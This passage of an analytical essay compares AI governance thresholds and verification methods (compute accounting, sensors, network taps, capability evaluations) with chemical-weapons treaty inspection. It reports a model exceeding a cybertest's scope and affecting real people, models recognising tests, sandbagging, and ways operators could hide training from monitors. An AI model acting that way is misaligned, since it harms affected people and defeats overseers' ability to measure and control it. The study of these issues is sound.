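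Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year and based on several measures besides compute. This would keep the regulator's workload steady. But it would cover the same share of models every year, whether or not any were dangerous, and would stop covering models with an older dangerous capability once enough other models scored higher.

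Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. For a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, their median forecast was 14 to 16 new models a year. That number is manageable, but if the largest run grows fourfold a year, so does the threshold. With training efficiency improving sixfold a year, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed for a given dangerous capability would grow 24-fold every year.

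The exact number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is unknown because developers rarely publish their totals. Kaplan's correction suggests that counts based on outside estimates include some Claude models that never crossed the threshold. The forecast could still prove right by 2028. But in 2025 the threshold was expected to cover too many models, and so far, at least at Anthropic, it has covered fewer than outsiders thought.

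Another option is to regulate companies, whose budgets are easier to track than a model's lineage. Epoch AI suggests this because it avoids defining each kind of compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that drops the compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. A California bill from December 2026 would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies can devote to AI that improves itself. A state office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

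A company threshold deals with distillation quite well, because it covers a large developer's small models as well as its big ones. It is less suited to a treaty, because a government laboratory has no revenue and its spending may be secret. Inspectors working from a list of five companies would also have no reason to look at an unknown sixth organisation.

### Compute compared with tonnage

A threshold set in tonnes of a chemical stays useful as a proxy for danger longer than one set in training compute. A chemical product contains atoms from its precursors, so each tonne of product requires a minimum amount of precursor. If a factory already turns 80 per cent of a precursor into product, even a perfect process could reduce the amount it needs by only a fifth. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability.

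The CWC's members have not had to change the 30-tonne threshold at which a plant must declare a Schedule 3 chemical since 1997. If that threshold had to fall as fast as the compute needed for a given AI capability, at a rate of sixfold a year, it would drop to less than 4 kilograms within five years. The CWC's members took 20 months to add the Novichoks to Schedule 1, and in that time a compute threshold would become almost twenty times too high. California's proposed quarterly adjustments would keep the error to a factor of about 1.6, but they would depend on one state office and would not need 193 governments to agree.

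Treaty drafters could instead set the initial threshold low enough to allow for several years of progress. The threshold would have to start at about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP to still cover, three years later, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. That is less than Meta used in 2024 to train its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

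## Checking a declaration of computing use

A low threshold stays useful for longer as training methods improve, but it is harder to enforce because a small training run needs fewer chips or less time. Chip-days measure chips and time together, with one chip-day equal to one chip working for one day.

An NVIDIA H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed carries out roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

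| Operations in the run | Chip-days | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ (California's threshold) | 2.9 million | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) | 290,000 | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 4.6 × 10²³ (a threshold that allows for three years of progress) | 13,300 | 3 hours | 13 days |

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts. That is about as much as 115,000 American homes use on average, and it is hard to hide. A thousand chips draw only 1.4 megawatts, which would hardly stand out on an industrial estate, but training would take eight years, and the model would be long out of date by then. A run of 10²⁶ operations is therefore either hard to hide or very slow, while a run of 4.6 × 10²³ can be done quickly on a small number of chips.

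Newer chips make concealment easier. If a new chip is four times as fast as an old one and draws twice the power, 1,000 new chips finish the largest run in two years instead of eight, using half as much electricity in total.

By the same arithmetic, a project on the scale that Baker and colleagues consider, such as 5,000 of the slower chips working for 90 days, would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The methods they describe might therefore be enough to enforce the EU's threshold, but probably not a much lower one.

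### Finding the chips

An inspectorate would probably start by checking records. Few companies make high-end AI chips, so inspectors could compare the makers' sales with the buyers' inventories, much as the OPCW compares one country's chemical exports with another's imports. Chips can also carry serial numbers, which makes them easier to trace than a bulk chemical such as phosgene.

Inspectors could use these records to calculate the most computing a country could do, but small gaps matter. If a country had 2 million chips and the records omitted 1 per cent of them, the missing 20,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under five months. The records would also reveal who is buying chips and how many, information that companies consider commercially sensitive and armed forces may consider secret. Inspectors could start with existing sales records, though they would struggle to trace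 chips that had changed hands before the treaty.

Next they could look for large data centres. Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and can be taken without local consent. Electricity records can show roughly how heavily a site is being used. This evidence is available now and reveals few secrets, but it doesn't show whether the chips are being used to train a model, answer customers' questions or do something unrelated to AI. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. They also prefer to account for chips rather than electricity, because electricity has many other uses.

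Inspectors at a data centre could then check a random sample of serial numbers against the inventory. If 1 per cent of 100,000 declared chips had gone elsewhere, a sample of about 230 would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Inspectors would see the site's layout and the type of equipment, although the operator could cover sensitive items, as chemical plant operators do. They would need permission to enter but no new technology.

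AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, where they could examine the hardware and question employees. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from these inspectors to taking off from a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison seems too optimistic if the data centre is already busy with permitted work, because an inspector standing beside a rack of chips can't see what the chips are calculating.

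It is much easier to check that a data centre is switched off than to check what it is computing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who surveyed the field, concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites could help confirm the shutdown. Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

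### Logging the work

Inspectors need the operator's records to find out how the chips have been used. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that leading AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing between activities, and that outside auditors check the reports. The purpose is "pacing", or deliberately delaying the development of AI with a given level of ability.

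Lifland argues that nearly every pacing proposal short of switching off the chips needs these disclosures. If a rule only required companies to monitor their models for misconduct, for example, a company could still run an unmonitored model on chips the auditors didn't know about. Auditors therefore have to check that the report is complete as well as correct.

Dean and Larsen explain how a company could produce such a report in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). The company would log every job in GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work), then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of hours on an H100.

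The log sorts jobs into research and development (R&D), inference for customers, inference for the company's own use, and monitoring. Each entry records which person or account ran the job, on which type of chip, and when. R&D entries also list the code and data, and inference entries list the model and whether its output is used for training.

The company then regroups the jobs for publication. Dean and Larsen give this invented example of a company that is not restricting its research:

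| Use of computing | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answers through apps and other software | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | Conversations that the company trains on | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Programs that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities R&D | Better algorithms and data, training more capable models | 64% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with little effect on capability | 4% |
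| Idle | Spare chips, breakdowns, racks not yet in use | 7% |

Capabilities R&D takes 66 per cent of computing if it includes the conversations used in training. In the example of a company that is pacing, capabilities R&D takes 20 per cent and customers get 51 per cent.

The company might publish these figures every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities research. Dean and Larsen want false disclosures to carry legal consequences. They suggest including the disclosure first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in something with stronger penalties, such as the company's financial reports.

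They concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even under significant adversarial pressure. That would be accurate enough to tell 66 per cent from 20 per cent. But if it means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, a company with 100,000 chips could misreport the work of 6,000, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 16 months. A company with a million chips could do it in 48 days. As with material balances at chemical plants, the same percentage error lets more go undetected at a larger site.

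The categories are also open to interpretation. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capabilities R&D, even if it also improves safety, and they acknowledge many edge cases. Auditors could agree on a project's exact GPU-hours but disagree about its category. This kind of disclosure therefore meets the identity condition less well than a rule that only counts operations.

Even a simple count of computing use needs agreed rules on what to include, and the EU and California define this differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) sets out seven principles for making such rules practical and hard to game without discouraging companies from managing risks. If safety tests counted towards a limit on computing, for example, a developer could stay within the limit by running fewer of them.

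A developer could also split a large job into smaller ones to avoid a threshold, as some bank customers break up a large cash deposit to avoid a reporting rule. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that companies renting out computing could probably detect this, under realistic assumptions about what they can observe. The finding is less reassuring if the developer owns the data centre, because the company under inspection then keeps the records.

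### Testing the log

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance by itself if states implemented it fully. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Using several layers means that anyone trying to cheat has more checks to evade.

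Inspectors can combine the sensor layer with a rerun of part of the declared work. During training, a developer saves snapshots of the model's weights. An inspector can choose one, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared code and data, and check whether the result matches the following snapshot.

Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations is divided into 1,000 equal stretches, and 50 of them did not happen as declared. Inspectors who repeated 45 stretches chosen at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the false ones. But repeating them would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 130 days on a cluster of 1,000 chips.

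This test also requires some of the developer's most valuable secrets, including its weights, code and training data, so Baker and colleagues propose running it on small clusters that both sides have physically secured. Some technical problems remain unsolved. Chips can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors need to know how large a difference can arise without cheating. They also need tests to detect code and data designed to fool them.

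A successful repeat is good evidence that the declared run took place, but it doesn't show whether there was a second run on other chips, so inspectors also need the sensors. They could estimate the total amount of computing from power use and similar signals, then check whether the declared jobs account for it.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports an experiment with such a sensor. Kimpson used a coil outside the chip to record 23.4 hours of the electric current supplied to a GPU while it was idle, training or running inference. He then fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities (idling and inference), so the model was given no examples of training.

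The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training, continuous monitoring caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At that rate, a large data centre with 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable estimate, so inspectors could wait for several sensors to agree before investigating. But even a rate 100 times lower would leave 2,700 false alarms a day.

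The method also depends on an honest initial recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out idle time, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly when the chip is idle, so inspectors will notice the problem. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may miss later training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would therefore need a way to supervise the recording.

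Kimpson's test suits a ban on training better than a limit on its size. A chip working on a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations behaves much like one working on a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶, so inspectors would still have to add up the operations in the whole run. Lui (2026) similarly writes in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* that checking that chips run only permitted models could support a pause on training, while checking that training stays below a FLOP limit is arguably more demanding but would let some training continue.

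Training isn't always easy to distinguish from inference either. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task before the developer adjusts its weights. Dean and Larsen count those attempts as internal inference, although their purpose is to train the model.

### Network taps and secure chips

Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data, because each does only part of the work. A network tap copies some of this traffic so that inspectors can compare it with the log. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the evidence could identify each pass of data through a model and link it to a particular time and piece of hardware. Inspectors could then check the number of operations and much else, including whether a data centre ran only approved models.

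The traffic can also contain customers' conversations and company secrets. To protect these, the operator could keep the full record and give inspectors only a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. Inspectors could later choose a sample to examine on a secure computer and use the fingerprint to check whether the operator had changed it. Baker and colleagues think some taps could be added to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned equipment next to the chips.

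Security features inside chips could give inspectors the most detailed view and the smallest margin of error. For example, a chip could record what it ran and sign the record with a secret key. Some of these features are already common because they protect against hackers. A treaty needs more secure features, since a government would have to trust chips that a rival's companies may have designed or made. Insecure chips might need replacing, so this method is a poor choice for a treaty that has to start soon.

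Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need for such trust. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes work on proving that a particular response came from a particular model. A company first commits to a model, then supplies a proof with each response. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. But a proof about one response doesn't show how much computing went into training the model, or what the company's other chips were doing.

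These technical methods are still under development. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could gather trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that cheaters could probably evade the three technical layers until research and infrastructure improved substantially. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that one set of measures, including repeated calculations, might take about a year to set up. That would be fast for arms control, but AI can change a lot in that time.

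Technology won't determine whether governments accept the intrusion. Shih, Song and colleagues argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could let the United States and China cooperate on more shared risks by giving each more confidence that the other was keeping its commitments. But each would also have reason to worry that the other's monitoring equipment was a spying device. Baker and colleagues recommend vetting such equipment extensively and strictly limiting what it can do.

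### People who know

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation. A large secret training project needs engineers, data-centre staff and managers, and any of them might tell inspectors about it or give an inconsistent account. Suppose each person who knows about a project has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is 92 per cent if 50 people know, but 23 per cent if five do.

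In practice, people's decisions aren't independent, and a government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and might threaten the rest. Baker and colleagues therefore consider it unclear how well these programmes would work. They suggest narrow reporting rules that let an employee tell inspectors about a violation without publishing company secrets. Better lie detectors might make interviews more useful, but governments could abuse them.

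Intelligence gathering is the most established way to search for undeclared projects, and it does not require the other side's consent. But, as with challenge inspections, an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing a source, and other governments then have to take its word.

### Adding up chip-hours

Once inspectors have a count of chips and a log of jobs, they can draw up an account like the one for the paint additive factory. Here is an invented example for a data centre with 100,000 chips, over a 30-day month:

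| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 720 hours) | 72,000,000 |
| Declared training run | 43,200,000 |
| Serving customers | 16,800,000 |
| Tests and small experiments | 4,800,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 5,760,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 1,440,000 |

The gap is 2 per cent and might come from crashed jobs or poor records. At the speed assumed earlier, it could supply about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a fiftieth of California's threshold but more than four times the lowest threshold in the first table. If the gap recurred every month for a year, it would add up to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues also warn that small amounts of unaccounted-for computing at declared and undeclared sites could add up to a significant violation.

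Chip-hours meet part of the accounting condition well. Each chip provides 24 chip-hours a day, and an hour spent on one job isn't available for another. Inspectors therefore know the total before they open the log. They don't know it in advance at a chemical plant, because the plant can buy more precursor.

Inspectors have more difficulty checking how the operator spent those hours. At the factory, they can compare the precursor used with the additive produced. At the data centre, customers' bills can help confirm the hours spent on inference, and power readings can show whether chips were idle. But the only evidence of an internal experiment may be the operator's own files.

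Even a finished model is poor evidence of how much computing went into training it. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes whether its developer trained it on 10 trillion fragments of text or 20 trillion, although training on 20 trillion takes twice as many operations.

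## Dangerous capability as the controlled property

Nobody can tell exactly what a model can do from the number of operations used to train it, so a treaty might set its limit on capabilities instead. In a framework for domestic AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also exceed a threshold for revenue or research spending. It added that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time, in which case a threshold based on capabilities could make sense.

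A threshold based on dangerous capability would stay in the right place for longer than one based on training compute. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon will be about as dangerous in three years as it is today, however little compute it takes to train by then. But inspectors can enforce a capability threshold only if they can measure the capability.

### How developers word their thresholds

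A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which stricter rules begin to apply to a model. Several leading developers have published thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards.

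Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (quoted in *CB Threat Models*) to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar threshold for meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, measured against what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses the criterion of whether a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The framework has much the same criterion for help with high-impact cyber attacks.

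A model could cross one company's threshold and stay below another's if, for example, it offers much more than the tools of 2021 but little more than what a novice can find online today. Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on expected harm, which testers can't measure in a laboratory because it varies with how many people would try an attack and how well others could stop them.

None of these descriptions contains a number like the 30 tonnes at which a plant must declare phosgene. Two testers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the help was "significant". Governments have that kind of argument about chemicals when they draw up the Schedules, but for capability thresholds it could recur with every new model.

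### Capability, propensity, risk and scores

A locksmith who can open any front door in town has a capability. The locksmith's propensity is how inclined they are to burgle houses. The risk of a burglary depends on both, and on what is behind the doors and whether the neighbours are watching. A mark in a written locksmithing exam is a score, and someone could get a high mark without ever opening a lock.

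AI researchers measure the same four things separately, although one test can provide evidence of more than one. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute gave the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of the 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Whether it retrieved the data was evidence of its capability, while its behaviour outside the simulation was evidence of its propensity. A treaty limiting hacking ability would cover only the capability.

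The incident also shows that these tests can be dangerous in themselves. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The thresholds for biological weapons are about how much a model helps a person, so the most direct test is to give some people the model and see how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published trial in a physical laboratory.

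The trial began with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. The worry was that someone with little laboratory experience could learn to produce a virus with help from AI models and no human expert. The researchers turned this into five practical tasks, none of which involved a dangerous virus. The first was a basic exercise in measuring liquids. Three of the others, including growing cells, made up the core sequence. Each task had a pass mark. The researchers lowered one of these after the laboratory work had ended, but before they knew which participants belonged to which group.

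Elicitation is the effort put into getting a model to show its full ability. Here, participants could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They also had a four-hour course on using AI models.

The comparison group took the same course but then had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The study randomly assigned 77 participants to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know who had used AI.

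| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, participants with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row is one person, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in the second row narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and the difference in the third meets it. Participants with AI also got further through the work, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

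Whether the models crossed a threshold depends on what "significantly help" means. If it means tripling a novice's chance of success, they probably didn't, since the whole range is below three. If it means doubling, the trial is inconclusive.

So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that, at the rates they found, a trial of this size would have only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 640 people, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with a 5 per cent false alarm rate.

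The result is also weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. More skilled users might have benefited more from the same models. But the laboratory was already equipped and stocked, whereas an attacker would have to find and pay for the equipment and supplies.

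Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. The figures are also old by AI standards, because OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the eight-week trial ended, and the results came out about six months after the laboratory work finished. The chemicals in a drum would not become more toxic while an inspector waited six months for a result. But if a treaty relied on AI trials like this one, companies would probably have replaced each model before its results were ready.

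### How much computing the tester allows

Tests that leave out the human are quicker, but the result depends on when the tester stops the model.

AISI tested models on hacking, programming, mathematics and other skills, with different limits on how many tokens they could use. On its own hacking tasks, the success rate rose steadily with the limit, and about 8 per cent of the tasks went unsolved until models could use at least 10 million tokens. In one simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million. By comparison, the heaviest user in the trial by Hong and colleagues used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks.

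AISI also measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete four times out of five. For the models best at hacking, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Two honest inspectors could therefore test the same model on the same tasks with different token limits and get results that differ by a factor of seven. The upward trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit.

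Inspectors could deal with some of this by agreeing on a standard budget limit. Their readings would then match, but would still be too low if real users could exceed that limit. AISI recommends testing at several limits and reporting the whole curve. It is also trying to define a minimum budget above which a model does not reach harder tasks.

The tester's budget matters less for some skills. On a set of healthcare questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. AISI finds that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. A threshold for hacking is therefore especially sensitive to the tester's budget.

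Testers can also run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. METR (2026) could not establish a limit from those tasks and said it would need to develop more hard ones. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. The tests behind a capability threshold need frequent replacement, even though its wording may last for years.

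### What failure in a test shows

If a model completes a dangerous task under controlled conditions, it can do that task, and little statistical analysis is needed to establish this. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model can't do the task.

Suppose a model tries a hacking task 50 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each try is p, and the tries are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 5.8 per cent, so a tester can't rule out a success rate just below that at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An attacker who made 100 tries at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

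| Failures in a row | Highest success rate the tester can't rule out | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,800 | 0.05% | 5% |

At 50 million tokens a try, the last row would take 290 billion tokens for a single task.

Repetition helps some attackers more than others. A hacker can often try again within minutes and can tell whether an attack has worked, while someone in a laboratory may need weeks for each attempt and might not know what went wrong. Attempts also may not be independent, because a model that lacks essential knowledge could fail every time for the same reason. The table therefore applies best to tasks that a model sometimes gets right by luck or by choosing a different approach.

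Chemical inspectors also have to draw conclusions from not finding something, but they can choose how many vessels to sample, and each sample gives a fairly definite answer about that vessel. If an AI model fails a task fifty times, evaluators still can't be sure that it is incapable of that task, let alone other tasks.

### Tests that the model may recognise

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars could detect a laboratory emissions test and reduce pollution during it. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Testers of AI models face a similar problem, because a model may detect a test and behave differently during it, even if nobody deliberately programmed it to.

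Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and records of conversations and other work from 61 datasets. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model would rate the test example as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. The figure for people was 92 per cent.

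*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research in simulations where they worked as research assistants at an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage. But two of the Claude models tested could distinguish the simulations from real use when asked to, which makes good behaviour in the simulations less reassuring.

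Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests after the hacking incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference. The question remained open even though the incident was well documented and Anthropic had access to its own models.

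Evaluation awareness distorts tests of propensity more than tests of capability. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test gives a false picture of its propensity, but its score on a hacking task is still accurate unless it underperforms on purpose. Deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, can come from the model itself or from a developer who trains it to hide an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists evaluation awareness and the possibility that the models are stronger than the company believes among its limitations.

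Taylor, Black and colleagues tested how well sandbagging can be detected in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the underperforming models but could not do so reliably. Methods that examined a model's internal workings were promising but raised false alarms.

Further training worked better. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the underperforming models' full ability. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart. That wouldn't matter to an inspector enforcing a capability threshold, who needs to find out how much the model can do, not whether it was hiding anything. But the inspector would need permission to train a copy of the model, and for some dangerous tasks there might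 be no correct demonstration that anyone could safely supply.

The operator of a chemical plant can hide a drum, dilute its contents or lead inspectors to the wrong building, but a chemical sample can't detect a test, so once it is in the machine, its composition determines the result. With a model, even getting the right sample is difficult, because an inspector has to know that the copy under test is the one the company uses. The cryptographic proofs that Anthropic is developing might eventually help with that, but they would not help if the right copy performed differently under test.

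### What outside reviewers saw at Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the closest thing so far to an outside inspection of a developer's claims. Anthropic argues in the report, among other things, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but made no redactions.

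Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a government that had read only the public version would have overestimated it.

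The conclusion relies heavily on the models having limited capabilities, so it is only as good as the evidence for those limits. The risk report covered Mythos 5, among other models, and METR had been unable to find an upper limit on its capabilities by testing alone. In June, METR had judged what the model probably couldn't do based partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. That is a reasonable way to form a judgement, but another inspector couldn't repeat it without the same information.

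METR later had much greater access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it.

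In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could not say anything firmer, even with extensive private data and Anthropic's cooperation. A chemical inspector with that much access would expect to know whether a plant had used more than 10 tonnes.

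The terms of access also differ from those of chemical inspection. A factory cannot veto the inspectors' conclusions. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary, although METR approved the final text. METR (2026) also said that it was gathering evidence about the model's ability to do AI research, not verifying compliance with any specific threshold.

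Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks the wording of the claims is as much of a problem as access. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. She worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Her criticism concerns loss of control more than weapons, for which testers at least have a clearer idea of what to look for, but a claim that a model could "significantly help" is also hard to verify or falsify.

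### A single scale of ability

A general measure of ability might be easier to standardise than a test for each dangerous skill. Anthropic uses one based on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, to place tests and models on the same scale.

In a simple version, the expected score of a model with ability C on a test with difficulty D is

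score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s determines how sharply the score rises with ability. With s set to 1, a model of ability 3 should score 88 per cent on a test of difficulty 1 and 27 per cent on a test of difficulty 4. A researcher who has only the harder test result can work backwards to an ability of 3 and predict the score on the easier test. With many models and tests, the computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores.

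Anthropic's version of the index has become part of a debate about pacing. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company adopt limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but objected that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the same point he made in comparing GPT-4o and o1.

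More of his figures, as summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show the same divergence. Three successive Claude models with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902), so it predicted text better, but it scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warned that companies could change the loss figure by adjusting details of training or measurement. A limit on loss could also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

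Kaplan wants to combine measures of general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research into one index. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The index would be a better guide to progress than loss alone, but an inspector would find it hard to use as a legal limit. Companies measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the figures. An index has a related weakness, because its value depends on which tests go into it and how many tokens the model may use on them.

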